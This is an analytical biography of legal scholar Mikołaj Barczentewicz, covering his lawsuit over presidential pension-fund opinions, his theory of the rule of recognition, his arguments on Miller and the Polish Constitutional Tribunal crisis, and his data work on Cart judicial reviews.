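# Mikołaj Barczentewicz: a legal scholar's career from Polish and British public law to digital and AI regulation

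## Legal training in Warsaw and Oxford, and the doctoral thesis

Mikołaj Barczentewicz is a legal scholar at the University of Surrey in Guildford, England. Most of his recent work is about the regulation of digital technology, including online platforms, privacy, crypto-assets and artificial intelligence. He first worked on legal philosophy and on public law, the law on how a state is constituted and how its institutions may act. Much of his earlier work is about judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully or, in some countries, whether a statute is constitutional.

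His profile on his own website, *Mikołaj Barczentewicz*, lists him as Associate Professor (Reader) in Law at Surrey and research director of the university's Law and Technology Hub. He also leads a project on the regulation of crypto-finance and is a research associate of an Oxford programme on the foundations of law and constitutional government. His main affiliation outside the universities is with the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US-based research organisation that applies economic analysis to law and regulation. ICLE's profile, *Mikołaj Barczentewicz*, describes him as a senior scholar of innovation policy and lists the same two Surrey posts. Surrey's page, *Dr Mikolaj Barczentewicz*, looks like the oldest of the three because it still lists him as a fellow of a Stanford and Vienna technology-law forum, while ICLE dates his Stanford fellowship to 2021–2023.

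These profiles are not independent, since Surrey's biography of him and his own share whole sentences. Their agreement shows little more than that his employer accepts his account. The best outside evidence for the years before Surrey is a set of court documents from a case he brought against the president of Poland.

### Warsaw: law practice and open lawmaking

Barczentewicz received the *magister prawa*, the standard Polish law degree, from the University of Warsaw in 2011. According to ICLE, he worked as a web developer and information architect before he practised law. He then worked as a trainee lawyer and associate at the Warsaw firm Domański Zakrzewski Palinka, where he handled EU, competition, pharmaceutical and constitutional law. ICLE gives no dates for these jobs. He received his first Oxford degree in 2013 after a course that normally takes one year, so he probably left for England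 in the autumn of 2012. The European University Institute, in its profile *Mikołaj Barczentewicz*, also reports that he studied and practised Polish and EU law in Poland before his graduate work at Oxford.

In Warsaw he was also an expert at the Civic Development Forum (Fundacja FOR), a free-market think tank, on projects about government transparency and the reform of lawmaking. In a Polish post collected on his website's *Blog* page, he discussed politicians' promises to change the law on drunk driving immediately after a fatal crash in the town of Kamień Pomorski. He did not blame the politicians, because calling for caution wins no votes. He argued that, for this reason, they should not be able to change the law overnight after each publicised tragedy.

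### The lawsuit over the pension-fund opinions

The case against the president arose from a dispute over pensions. Polish workers paid part of their contributions into open pension funds (OFE). In 2011 the government cut that part from 7.3% to 2.3% with effect from 1 May, a decision that the polling institute CBOS described as highly controversial in *Opinie o obniżeniu składki przekazywanej do OFE* (2011). One opponent, the Civic Development Forum (FOR), argued in *Opinia Fundacji FOR na temat zmian ustaw* (2011), dated 31 March, that neither the public debt nor the EU's excessive-deficit procedure could justify the cut, and that other measures would reduce the state's borrowing needs further. By then both chambers of parliament had passed the statute making the cut. President Bronisław Komorowski could sign it, refuse to sign it, or send it to the Constitutional Tribunal, which decides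 whether Polish statutes comply with the constitution.

The Supreme Administrative Court recounted what happened next in its order *I OSK 20/12* (2012). The published text identifies the claimant only as "M. B.", but the initials, defendant, statute and year match the case that Barczentewicz describes on his blog as his own.

In April 2011 he asked the head of the president's Chancellery for every expert report, legal opinion and official document on the statute, and for the opinions on its earlier draft. The director of the Chancellery's legal office refused in May, writing that the opinions were part of an internal process and contributed to the analysis but did not determine the president's decision. The director called that decision a prerogative, which in Polish law means an official act that the president can perform without the prime minister's countersignature.

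Barczentewicz then sued for inaction, the standard complaint against an authority that fails to deal with a request. He argued that he had asked for existing documents, which the public had probably paid for, and not about the president's plans or intentions. Parliament and the ministries already published opinions of the same kind. The president's lawyer replied that the constitution regulates how every other body takes part in lawmaking but sets no procedure for the president's deliberation. The lawyer also argued that legal opinions are evaluations and not facts, that copyright protected the texts, and that the request had gone to the head of the Chancellery, so the president could hardly have ignored it.

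A 2001 statute on access to public information treats any information on public matters as public information. Polish administrative courts had read that phrase broadly, to cover whatever public authorities produce within their powers and any outside documents they use to carry out their tasks, even if someone else owns the copyright. The information must concern facts, but the content of an existing opinion counts as a fact. On 6 October 2011 the Provincial Administrative Court in Warsaw applied this test and found for Barczentewicz. The judges observed that there would have been no point in commissioning the opinions if they had been as unnecessary to the decision as the president's side suggested. They ordered the president to deal with the request within 14 days of receiving the final judgment.

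The president appealed, and the Supreme Administrative Court was far more sympathetic to him. In its order of 22 March 2012, the court accepted that the president's final decision on a statute is public information, but it thought that a duty to release all the material behind that decision would undermine the essence of the prerogative. It reasoned that the public would try and fail to reconstruct the president's reasoning from the opinions, because his real reasons lie *in pectore*, within his own breast. The court suspended the case and asked the Constitutional Tribunal whether the access statute, read this widely, was compatible with the president's constitutional powers. The case therefore involved judicial review of both an official's silence and a statute.

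The Tribunal sat as a full bench, according to its English summary, *Access to public information P 25/12* (2013). In its judgment of 13 November 2013, *Wyrok Trybunału Konstytucyjnego z dnia 13 listopada 2013 r*, it ruled that the wide reading was "not inconsistent" with the president's power to sign or refuse to sign a statute, and it discontinued the rest of the proceedings. The ruling removed the constitutional obstacle that had troubled the Supreme Administrative Court.

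The account of how the case ended comes from Barczentewicz himself. In a post whose title translates as "I won against President Komorowski over the OFE opinions", he reported that a judgment that day had settled the dispute, finding that the president was acting unlawfully by maintaining that expert opinions written for him were not public information. A later post, "The culture of secrecy is still strong after the president's defeat", places the win in March and names the Supreme Administrative Court. The year was almost certainly 2014, when Barczentewicz was already a graduate student at Oxford. In the later post, he also complained that the president's officials were still resisting even elementary openness in lawmaking.

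Part of the explanation may be that the Warsaw court, ruling in a suit for inaction, had ordered the president only to deal with the request, not to hand over the documents. As the lawyer Marek Domagała explains in a case comment, *Glosa do wyroku Wojewódzkiego Sądu Administracyjnego w Warszawie z 13 października 2016* (2017), an authority can deal with such a request either by releasing the information or by issuing a formal refusal, which the applicant must then challenge separately.

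Other rulings limited access to such opinions. In *Law-making must be accountable*, the transparency group Sieć Obywatelska complained in 2017 that the Supreme Administrative Court had let the president treat opinions on the OFE statute as internal documents in one case and had kept their authors' names from the public in another. Domagała describes a judgment of 29 February 2012 in which the same court distinguished opinions on a measure already before parliament from opinions on a draft not yet formally submitted, and held that the access-to-information statute did not cover the latter. In 2016 the Warsaw court relied on that judgment to refuse access to opinions that the Chancellery had commissioned on the disputed election of Constitutional Tribunal judges. Domagała thought the ruling was wrong even under the 2012 precedent, since parliament had already acted when the Chancellery ordered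 the opinions. Barczentewicz's suit had produced a fairly important constitutional ruling, but three years later a court could still refuse a very similar request.

### Oxford and the rule of recognition

Barczentewicz took three law degrees at Oxford, by his own account. He received two master's degrees with distinction: the Magister Juris (MJur), a taught degree for lawyers from civil-law countries, in 2013, and an MPhil in 2014, with a thesis called *Unconstitutional Constitutional Change*. He received his doctorate (DPhil) at University College in 2020, with a thesis called *Constitutional Change and the Rule of Recognition*. He taught constitutional law, jurisprudence, EU law and Roman law at the university and, according to ICLE, held a lectureship at Jesus College. He moved to Surrey in 2017, three years before he received the doctorate.

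The title of the doctoral thesis refers to the rule of recognition, an idea of H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford philosopher whose book *The Concept of Law* (1961) still shapes much of legal philosophy. Suppose a driver in a small country contests a parking fine. The fine is valid because the town council made a parking rule. The council could make the rule because a statute lets councils regulate streets, and the statute is law because the national assembly passed it by a majority and printed it in the official gazette. No earlier statute explains why passing and printing make something law. They do so because the country's judges, police and civil servants share this test and treat it as binding. These officials apply whatever meets the test, disregard whatever fails it, and reproach a colleague who does otherwise. Their shared test is the rule of recognition. Unlike every other rule in the system,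 it exists because officials accept and practise it, not because a further legal rule makes it valid.

This makes it hard to explain how the test can change. If judges in the same country begin, one case at a time, to set aside statutes that conflict with an old charter of rights, the first judge to do so breaks the law by the existing test. Suppose that thirty years later every court does it, every minister expects it, and a judge who ignores the charter is the one at fault. The law has changed at its base, yet it is hard to identify a legal act that changed it. Hart was fairly relaxed about such cases because he thought that if the courts' move succeeds, its success supplies the authority it lacked at the time. His account describes the outcome well enough, but a judge in the fifth year could not use it to decide which rule to follow.

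Barczentewicz made this the subject of his doctorate. On the *Legal philosophy* page of his website, he describes the thesis as an account of legal change that extends to the foundations of legal systems, by which he means Hart's rules of recognition. He later used the idea in the dispute over *Miller*, the British litigation of 2016 and 2017 on whether ministers could start withdrawal from the EU without an Act of Parliament.

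He was already exploring the theme in journalism. An essay for the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*, whose title means "A successful coup d'état in law", discussed a dispute between Polish judges and a former justice minister, Jarosław Gowin, over transfers of judges that deputies had signed in the minister's place. Most people saw the dispute as a personal feud, but Barczentewicz thought it raised a question about legality and how law changes. In July 2015 he applied the question of his MPhil thesis to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the US Supreme Court's decision for a constitutional right to same-sex marriage, asking whether the court had changed the constitution in a way that the constitution itself forbids. He read Chief Justice Roberts's dissent as making roughly that accusation and thought the accusation failed as a matter of existing law, though his short post did not fully defend that view.

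"Constituent Power and Constituent Authority" appeared in the *University of Connecticut Law Review* in 2021, the year after his doctorate. Constituent power is the power to make or remake a constitution without relying on any power that the law confers. In the abstract, Barczentewicz distinguishes two things that writers confuse under this name. One is a factual capacity to bring a new constitution about, and the other is a normative power, such as a moral right to do so. Anyone who relies on the normative power first has to defend some moral or political theory. He refuses to define constituent power as whatever changes the rule of recognition, because that definition would probably include some changes that do not belong and exclude others that do. He also holds that a change in the rule of recognition can be, in a sense, an exercise of constituent power and still be entirely lawful.

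That last claim conflicts with the natural assumption that a change at the foundations must be a kind of revolution, but it might hold in the small country. Suppose the assembly uses its ordinary procedure to tell the judges to set aside statutes that conflict with the charter, and the judges start doing so. Nobody has broken any rule, yet officials end up accepting a different test. A sceptic could answer that the ultimate rule is still "do what the assembly says", and the assembly has said something new. Which view is right depends on what the judges would do if the assembly changed its mind and they had to choose between obeying it and continuing to apply the charter.

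### The Illuminati problem

"The Illuminati Problem and Rules of Recognition", which Barczentewicz lists in *Research papers* as published in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies* in 2018, also concerns what officials really accept. Officials follow many regular practices, but only some of them are law. Judges may share a dress code, a habit of citing certain textbooks, or an unspoken policy of leniency towards first offenders. To take an example in the spirit of the title, suppose that every judge in a country secretly belonged to one brotherhood and decided cases by its private code, while writing judgments in the language of the statutes. The code would be systematic and would guide official conduct. If the rule of recognition is simply whatever officials regularly do, then the code, rather than the statutes, is the country's law. Most people would resist that conclusion, but it is hard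 to say on what ground.

The article addresses a practical question in American constitutional law. Originalists hold that the meaning of the US constitution became fixed at its adoption, and most of them argue that judges *ought* to follow that meaning. William Baude and Stephen Sachs defend a different version, "positive" originalism, which holds that judges must follow the original law because it still *is* the law by the standards that American officials themselves accept. An obvious reply is that American judges often decide cases in quite other ways. Whether the reply works depends on whether those other ways are part of the law or a widespread official practice that departs from it.

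Barczentewicz gives a two-part answer in the abstract on Surrey's page. First, he thinks legal philosophers have been too quick to assume that officials alone settle the content of the law. If the wider population also helps make the law what it is, then an official practice can fail to be law when measured against that population's understanding. The brotherhood's code would fail this test because nobody outside the brotherhood has heard of it. Second, to the extent that officials do settle the content of the law, they do so through their *genuine acceptance* of an ultimate rule, which requires more than conduct that fits the rule. His account of acceptance specifies a requirement of genuineness and gives a role to mental dispositions, so it considers how a person is inclined to think and respond as well as what that person has done so far.

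"The Social Basis of Ultimate Legal Rules: Hayek Meets Hart", a 2018 book chapter, is a companion to the first step. In it, Barczentewicz borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that people can follow rules they cannot state, and that such rules can form an order nobody designed. He also uses Hayek's "common opinion", the beliefs in a society on which every official practice of law depends, to complement Hart's model. In "The Limits of Natural Law Originalism", also from 2018, he defends Baude and Sachs against two scholars who wanted to base originalism on natural law. He worries that these critics described what the law should be and presented it as what the law is.

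Hart's own account raises an objection to the appeal to genuine acceptance. He allowed that officials may accept the rule of recognition for all kinds of reasons, including self-interest, inherited habit and the wish to do as others do. Genuine acceptance therefore cannot require moral conviction, or there would be no law where the judges were careerists. But if it requires only a settled readiness to apply the rule and to criticise those who break it, disciplined hypocrites seem to meet the requirement too, because they behave as sincere judges would in every case that actually arises. Dispositions help somewhat, since the hypocrites would act differently from sincere judges if the brotherhood dissolved or if pretence no longer benefited them. But nobody can run that experiment on a sitting court, and an originalist and an opponent can read the same American judgments and each claim the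 judges' real acceptance for their own side. Barczentewicz may well be right about what makes a rule law, but a lawyer could still be unable to find out which rule that is.

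## Constitutional disputes in Britain and Poland from 2015

In late 2015, while still working on his doctorate, Barczentewicz began commenting on two ongoing constitutional disputes. One was about the authority of EU law in Britain and, after the Brexit referendum, about who could take the country out of the EU. The other was about who had the right to sit on the Polish Constitutional Tribunal.

### EU law in Britain and the *Miller* case

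Before the referendum, Barczentewicz already held that EU law had force in Britain only because an Act of Parliament, the European Communities Act 1972, incorporated it, and only to that extent. In a November 2015 post, collected on his website's *Constitutional law* page, he wrote that the EU Court of Justice had a "somewhat imperialistic vision" of its own power because it claims the last word on the limits of EU competence. He pointed to two recent cases in which the UK Supreme Court had suggested that UK law has the final say. In *Judicial Duty Not to Apply EU Law* (2015), published in the *Law Quarterly Review* in 2017, he therefore argued that British courts must disregard an EU measure that goes beyond what the 1972 Act incorporated, regardless of the EU court's view.

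The November post appeared with the Judicial Power Project of Policy Exchange, a centre-right London think tank. The project's contributors mostly argue that British judges have taken over decisions that belong to Parliament and ministers. The *Public law* publication list on his website includes four pieces for the project between then and January 2017. Barczentewicz's conclusions suited the project's position, but his reasoning was mostly about the wording and history of a single statute, so a reader can check it without sharing the project's politics.

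The outcome of *Miller* depended on the same statute. After British voters chose to leave the EU in June 2016, the government planned to use the royal prerogative to give formal notice of withdrawal under Article 50 of the EU Treaty. The prerogative consists of powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name without a statute, including the power to make and leave treaties. Gina Miller and Deir Dos Santos sued, arguing that ministers first needed an Act of Parliament.

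The two sides agreed on much of the law. Ministers may enter and leave treaties freely because in Britain a treaty does not by itself change domestic law, a principle called dualism. They may not use the prerogative to change domestic law or to frustrate a statute. The dispute arose from section 2(1) of the 1972 Act, which made rights arising "from time to time" under the European treaties enforceable in British courts without further legislation. If ministers left the treaties, people in Britain would lose rights they held under domestic law, such as the right to vote in European Parliament elections. *People get ready!*, a paper on the later withdrawal legislation, explains that they would lose these rights even if the 1972 Act stayed on the statute book.

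The High Court found for the claimants in November 2016, and on 24 January 2017 the Supreme Court upheld the result by eight votes to three. *The Rule of Recognition and Sources of Law in Miller* quotes the majority's view that under the Act EU law became a source of UK law and took precedence over all domestic sources, including statutes. The majority concluded that removing such a source is a fundamental constitutional change, which ministers cannot make alone. The Act did not mention withdrawal, and the majority counted this against the government because ministers could leave these treaties only if Parliament had given them the power to do so. Lord Reed, dissenting, thought Parliament had given EU law effect only on condition that the treaties applied to the UK, so leaving them would be consistent with the Act.

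Barczentewicz had been writing about the case since October 2016, when he answered a post by the public lawyer Mark Elliott. He thought Elliott had read the government's main argument uncharitably, though he also faulted the government for explaining it badly. But after the High Court's ruling, Elliott and Hayley Hooper argued that the judges had read too much into the principle that the Crown cannot change the law without a statute. Elliott was also wary of an argument both sides had accepted in court, that notice under Article 50 could not be withdrawn. In a footnote, his *Supreme Court's judgment in Miller in search of constitutional principle* (2017) calls this question arguably "a red herring", citing the barrister George Peretz's view that the prerogative should not remove statutory rights even if Parliament could still step in later. Barczentewicz had also called the question unnecessary,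 but for the opposite reason, since he thought the claimants ought to lose even if notice was irrevocable.

On 18 November 2016 he took a different approach and pointed to an awkward consequence of the High Court's reasoning. If British ministers voted in the EU Council for a regulation reducing the compensation airlines owe to delayed passengers, passengers in Britain would lose part of a right through section 2(1), without an Act of Parliament approving the loss. If ministers could never reduce rights in this way, they had been breaking constitutional law, on and off, since 1973. Barczentewicz called this conclusion "staggeringly surprising" but said that he was neither defending nor attacking it. The Supreme Court majority answered the problem by distinguishing changes in the content of EU law, which Parliament had agreed to accept through the 1972 Act, from a decision to end EU law's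 role as a source of domestic law altogether. The distinction deals with the airline example fairly well, but it relies heavily on the idea that Parliament had meant to protect that role.

### His two arguments about the 1972 Act

Barczentewicz attacked that idea in *Miller, Statutory Interpretation, and the True Place of EU Law in UK Law*, a 2017 article in the journal *Public Law* that he summarised on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs. He first pointed out that Parliament passed the 1972 Act in October 1972, but the UK joined the European Communities only on 1 January 1973, after ministers had ratified the accession treaty under the prerogative. In between, section 2(1) was law but had no European rights to enforce. The ministers' decision to join then brought a large body of European law into force in Britain, a change at least as significant as leaving would be. Yet it is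 far from clear that Parliament had given ministers express authority to join, which the majority said they needed in order to leave.

The majority's main reply was that it was "most improbable" that Parliament had left ministers free to end the domestic effect of EU law. Barczentewicz thought this was anachronistic because the judges were reading a 1972 statute as if Parliament had passed it in 2016, after European law had been becoming part of British life for more than forty years. In 1972, nobody found it odd that ministers took the UK out of the European Free Trade Association without a statute.

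His second argument also depends on section 1 of the Act, which defines the treaties whose rights take effect in British law through section 2(1). The definition covers certain "ancillary" treaties that the UK might enter later. Under section 1(3), such a treaty counts only if the government names it in an order and each House of Parliament approves the order by resolution. A resolution is a vote of one House and is much easier to obtain than an Act.

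The legislative history shows that the subsection's supporters believed a major amending treaty would otherwise take effect in Britain automatically once ministers had entered it, with no binding role for Parliament. They added the two resolutions to give Parliament a say. If the *Miller* majority was right that ministers had always needed an Act before making a major change to the UK's relationship with Europe, then section 1(3) made such changes easier, by replacing an Act with two resolutions. Barczentewicz observed that this would have surprised those who worked on the bill.

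He had already made this argument in January 2017, before the Supreme Court ruled, in a paper for the Judicial Power Project. He wrote that Parliament had tried to influence the use of the treaty power without authorising it, since everyone assumed that the Crown had the power anyway. He added that statutes often presuppose a treaty, as the later one on European Parliament elections did, and may have nothing left to operate on if the treaty ends. After the judgment, a second paper from the project, *Brief observations on the final Miller judgment*, also relied on section 1, noting that Parliament could have authorised the Crown to ratify the treaties and conspicuously chose not to.

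The time-gap argument is the weaker of the two. When ministers joined, they carried out a plan for which Parliament had just legislated, whereas leaving would undo it, so one could think that only leaving needs fresh authority. Section 1(3) is harder to explain away, because it records what Parliament thought ministers could do. A defender of the majority can say that it deals with adding treaties, not with leaving them all. Barczentewicz admitted that governments had later hardly used the subsection for treaties amending the European ones. Parliament usually passed an Act instead, and in 2008 it made an Act compulsory for certain treaty amendments. This could mean that everyone had come to regard an Act as constitutionally necessary, or that Parliament knew an Act would not be necessary unless it imposed the requirement.

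The disagreement is about how to interpret Parliament's silence. If ministers keep their treaty powers until a statute removes them, Barczentewicz and Lord Reed have the stronger argument, and the materials from 1972 support it. Those materials matter much less if a change of this size always requires clear permission. The dispute soon lost its practical importance because Parliament authorised the notice in March 2017, months before his article came out.

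### The Polish Tribunal dispute of 2015

The Polish crisis raised a more basic problem, because the country's institutions disagreed about who its constitutional judges were. Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*, traces it to the final weeks of a government led by the liberal-centrist Civic Platform. Barczentewicz set out many of the later steps in an article for Völkerrechtsblog, *How many members does the Polish Constitutional Court have?* (2016). The main events were these:

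- **June to October 2015:** The outgoing majority passed a new statute on the Tribunal and used it to fill five of the fifteen seats. Three of these fell vacant on 6 November, and the other two only on 2 and 8 December, after the new parliament had begun its term.
- **25 October:** The right-wing Law and Justice party won the parliamentary election. President Andrzej Duda, who came from the same party, refused to swear in the October judges.
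- **25 November and 2 December:** The new majority in the Sejm, the lower house, declared the October elections invalid and then elected five judges of its own. Duda took their oaths.
- **3 December:** The Constitutional Tribunal, in case K 34/15, upheld the legal basis for filling the three November seats and struck it down for the two December seats.
- **9 December:** In case K 35/15 the Tribunal struck down parts of the new majority's first amendment to the statute.
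- **Late December:** Parliament passed a second amendment, requiring at least thirteen judges and a two-thirds majority in many cases. Until then five judges and a simple majority had usually been enough.

Barczentewicz's first contribution, a late-2015 post in Polish on his website, was about Britain. Critics of the new majority, among them the former Tribunal president Marek Safjan, had criticized the idea that whoever controls parliament embodies the will of the nation. Some added that it contradicted the British idea of the rule of law. Barczentewicz replied that this last claim was greatly exaggerated, since the sovereignty of Parliament is the highest principle of the British constitution, and no court could have questioned the Parliament in London if it had done what the Sejm did. He said he was defending neither the current Sejm nor the previous one.

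The post's correction about Britain is sound, but it does not support the Polish government's case, because Poland has a written constitution that ranks above statutes and a court to enforce it. In the terms of Barczentewicz's doctoral thesis, officials in the two countries accept different ultimate rules.

In another Polish post, he asked whether the Sejm had validly elected any Tribunal judges in 2015. The governing camp treated the election of judges and the constitutionality of the amendments as separate matters. Barczentewicz argued that if one accepted the position of the justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, and others, neither the October nor the December elections were valid. This was a serious problem for the government, which wanted to keep its five judges and so needed a legal defect that affected the October elections but not the December ones.

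### Counting the judges

In the January 2016 article, Barczentewicz discussed case K 47/15, in which the Tribunal was about to review the second amendment. The new quorum made the review contentious. Andrzej Rzepliński, the Tribunal's president, had decided to set the new procedure aside, act directly on the constitution and summon the full court. He named ten judges, so he recognised neither group of judges elected in 2015. The government added its five and counted fifteen. Barczentewicz thought the Tribunal might soon settle on thirteen if it accepted the three valid October elections, though those three judges could not sit until Duda swore them in.

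He expected the Tribunal to strike down at least part of the amendment, and called any other result almost inconceivable. He was more critical of how the Tribunal had handled its own membership. The judgment of 3 December concerned the legal basis for electing judges, and the Tribunal had not yet ruled on whether any particular election was valid. The government could therefore still claim that other procedural defects had invalidated all five October elections. He also pointed out that the Tribunal's office had misdescribed the ruling of 9 December. In an anonymous statement of 23 December, the office said that the ruling had found three of the December elections unconstitutional, but it had dealt only with parts of the statute.

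That left two of the December judges, who had been elected and sworn in and whose seats nobody else could validly claim. Barczentewicz argued that if they were judges, Rzepliński should have included them in a full court, and that leaving them out might even be unlawful. Their presence would probably not change the result, and it would signal a willingness to compromise. It would not have satisfied the new statute, because adding them to the other ten would have made twelve judges, one short of the quorum.

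Something close to this happened. Twelve judges, including Julia Przyłębska and Piotr Pszczółkowski from the December group, sat when the Constitutional Tribunal (2016) gave judgment on 9 March. The Tribunal struck down the amendment over their dissents, as Barczentewicz had expected. Including the two judges did not end the dispute, because the government refused to publish the judgment. Szczerbiak recounts that Przyłębska became the Tribunal's president at the end of the year.

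Barczentewicz's distinction between a law and an election held under it is a fair reading of K 34/15, and many accounts of the crisis blur that distinction. In *From Parallel Constitutions to Schrödinger's Tribunals*, Kamil Joński (2026) treats the judgment as a proper resolution of the original dispute, which the new majority then reopened by refusing to implement it. Joński's view is supported by a part of the judgment that Barczentewicz did not discuss in his article, where the Tribunal held that the president must promptly swear in a judge whom the Sejm has elected. On that reading, Duda had no authority to decide for himself that the October elections were void, even if parliament still had arguments to make.

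By the autumn of 2016 Barczentewicz had less patience with the government. In January he had described an argument it could make, but ten months later he published a post whose title means "What is the government's argument about the Tribunal based on?" He wrote that he had been asking himself this for almost a year, and he asked readers to help him find the legal, rather than political, core of the government's case. He had not found it in the latest document in the dispute, Poland's official reply to the European Commission's recommendations.

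### The Oxford symposium of May 2017

On 9 May 2017 he helped to organise a symposium at Trinity College, Oxford, called "The Polish constitutional crisis and institutional self-defence". By his account, it was meant to let leading Polish legal theorists who were active in the public debate present that debate to their English colleagues. The invitees included people who did not accept each other's credentials.

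Lech Morawski, a legal philosopher, attended as a judge of the Tribunal. He was one of three people the new Sejm had elected to seats that its predecessor had already filled. In his speech, *The Polish constitutional crisis and institutional self-defence*, Morawski (2017) opened with Lincoln's Gettysburg Address and said that the government lacked the support of the establishment and of professors but had that of most ordinary people. In a passage that Joński quotes, he then presented the crisis as a clash between "liberal" and "republican" readings of the constitution. He said that republicans respect democracy and human rights but also emphasise patriotism, solidarity, a strong state and the role of the Catholic Church in public life. In practice, he said, they defend the traditional family and oppose abortion.

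The defence was candid, and perhaps came closest to answering the question Barczentewicz had asked the previous autumn. But Morawski's contrast concerns what the constitution means and does not explain why the October elections were invalid. People who want a republican reading still need a rule for deciding which judges may give it.

Another speaker, the Warsaw law professor Marcin Matczak, raised that point before his talk. Matczak (2017), in *Self-defence of public institutions in the Polish constitutional crisis*, said that his presence should not count as acknowledging that Morawski's appointment was legal. He praised Morawski as a philosopher whose books he admired, but said that under the Tribunal's own case law Morawski was not a lawfully appointed judge.

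### Judges working around the Tribunal

Barczentewicz later wrote with Matczak about how other Polish judges might respond to a Tribunal they could not trust. Their chapter in *Poland: Constitutionally Conforming Interpretation in Times of Constitutional Crisis* (Barczentewicz and Matczak 2023) concerns a technique that is unremarkable in normal times. If a statute can bear two meanings and only one agrees with the constitution, a court chooses that one. For example, if a statute lets an official cancel a trader's licence without mentioning a hearing, but the constitution requires one, a judge can read the statute as permitting cancellation only after a hearing. This protects the trader without anyone having to ask the Tribunal to strike down the statute.

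The last point became important after 2016. If the Tribunal will not enforce the constitution against the government, ordinary judges can do so in part by interpreting the law in individual cases. Barczentewicz and Matczak describe how legal academics came to see the technique as a way to decentralise constitutional review and get around a "subjugated and submissive" Tribunal. To find out whether judges had followed the academics, Barczentewicz and Matczak measured how often judges used the technique in a corpus of Polish court decisions.

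A count of this kind can show whether judges invoke the idea more often, and is better evidence of that than a few celebrated judgments. It is less good at showing why. A judge may mention the constitution in support of a result that the statute already required, or may reinterpret a statute without naming the method. The technique also cannot help when an unconstitutional provision is clear, because the judge has no other meaning to choose.

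The chapter differs sharply in tone from the 2015 posts. Barczentewicz had declined then to defend either parliament, but the chapter describes an "unrelenting onslaught" on the rule of law by the executive and the legislature, though some of that language may be Matczak's. The situation had also changed. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found against Poland in a case about the Tribunal's contested judges. In 2022 the Supreme Administrative Court, which had heard Barczentewicz's own suit over the pension-fund opinions, called the Tribunal "infected with lawlessness".

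The dispute remains open, with the political roles now partly reversed. *Halloween at the Constitutional Tribunal* (Schultz and Krzyżanowska, 2026) describes how judges supported by Donald Tusk's governing majority took over the Tribunal on 30 October 2026, and its president, Bogdan Święczkowski, and vice-president lost their posts. By 19 November the Supreme Court had rejected the government's position, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026). Eight judges adopted new rules for allocating the backlog of cases on 4 December, as Rzeczpospolita reported in *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK* (2026), while lawyers still disagreed about who belonged to the Tribunal.

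## Surrey: programming, court data and the teaching of AI regulation

Before he and Matczak counted how often Polish judges reinterpreted statutes to fit the constitution, Barczentewicz had tried similar research on British courts. At the University of Surrey, the former web developer began writing programs to find and sort court decisions. He first used technology mainly as a tool for his work on public law, and it gradually became the subject of his research and teaching.

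### His posts and the Law and Technology Hub

ICLE's profile of Barczentewicz lists posts as lecturer and senior lecturer after he moved to Surrey in 2017. It gives no dates for them, but other pages narrow them down. Solicitors Journal's *Mikolaj Barczentewicz*, an author page with one article from February 2020, describes him as a law lecturer. He signed a blog post as senior lecturer in May 2021. *Dr Mikołaj Barczentewicz*, a speaker's page for a conference panel that he dates to 2024, lists him as an associate professor. His full title in the University of Surrey's research profile, *Mikolaj Barczentewicz*, is Associate Professor in Law, Philosophy, and Technology. He also uses the title "Reader", the traditional British name for the rank below professor.

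He has also been research director of the Law and Technology Hub since the law school announced it in October 2019. According to the University of Surrey's *New Surrey Law and Technology Hub!* (2019), the Hub would bring together students, academics, businesses and practising lawyers to work on law and digital technology. The school planned placements with technology-minded firms and new optional modules on subjects such as smart contracts and artificial intelligence. Elizabeth Williams was the director, and Ryan Abbott led the research on AI.

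The announcement did not describe the research director's duties. The Hub seems to work mainly as a network, and Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Law and Technology Hub*, an entry in an outside directory, states that the Hub offers no funding. Research under the Hub's own name is hard to find. The clearest result linked to the Hub is a tool for searching videos of Supreme Court hearings, which Barczentewicz later worked on with one of the Hub's founding partners, Sophie Walker of the company Just Access.

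### What a *Cart* claim was

His main work with court data is about *Cart* judicial review, which once allowed the High Court in England and Wales to review the Upper Tribunal's refusal of permission to appeal. British tribunals decide disputes with the state over matters such as immigration, tax and benefits. A 2007 Act merged most of them into one structure, in which the First-tier Tribunal hears cases first and the Upper Tribunal hears appeals on points of law.

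Suppose the Home Office refuses a woman asylum, and the First-tier Tribunal dismisses her appeal after overlooking an important document. She needs permission to appeal further, so she asks the First-tier Tribunal and then the Upper Tribunal. If both refuse, she has no other appeal under the 2007 Act. In *Cart* (2011), the Supreme Court had to decide when someone in her position could still go to the High Court, according to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*.

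As a compromise, the Supreme Court allowed the High Court to review the refusal only if the claim raised an important point of principle or practice, or if there was some other compelling reason to hear it. According to the court's summary, available from the National Archives, the second ground could cover extreme consequences for one individual. The judges found that neither Mr Cart's case nor his fellow claimant's met the test.

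A High Court judge first decided on the papers whether a *Cart* claim could go ahead. If the judge allowed it and nobody asked for a hearing, the court quashed the Upper Tribunal's refusal and sent the case back. A claimant could therefore win without the High Court writing a judgment. The outcome of the appeal would appear only in a later Upper Tribunal decision, and the popular case-law databases carried very few of those.

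### Counting the successful claims

This gap misled the Independent Review of Administrative Law, a government-appointed panel chaired by Lord Faulks. In March 2021 it recommended abolishing *Cart* claims, which were the largest group of judicial review claims in the High Court. The panel had searched two databases, Westlaw and BAILII, and found 12 claims from 2012 to 2019 with what it called a positive result. It divided these by all 5,502 applications it believed people had made to get a success rate of 0.22%. The government accepted the figure and called the cost of these claims disproportionate. Lord Hope, one of the judges who decided *Cart*, also supported abolition and told the House of Lords that "our decision has not worked" (quoted in Tomlinson and Pickup 2021, *Putting the Cart before the Horse*).

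Tomlinson and Pickup objected that the panel had used the wrong source to count successful cases. Bell (2021), in *Digging for Information about Cart JRs*, agreed that the 12 cases were only the successes on BAILII. None of these critics had the data to calculate the actual success rate.

In *Should Cart Judicial Reviews be Abolished?*, Barczentewicz (2021) set out to supply it. He pointed out that the panel had divided the number of successes in a small, unrepresentative sample by the total number of claims, which understated the success rate.

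Successful claims did leave a record in Upper Tribunal decisions, so he then assembled more than 42,000 of these from the government's website, most of them unreported, and built a search engine that could run complex queries on them. The queries picked out decisions that looked like the sequel to a *Cart* claim. He read and classified all the cases they found for 2017 to 2020 himself. The queries would have missed any sequel worded in a way he had not anticipated, which is one reason to treat his count as a minimum.

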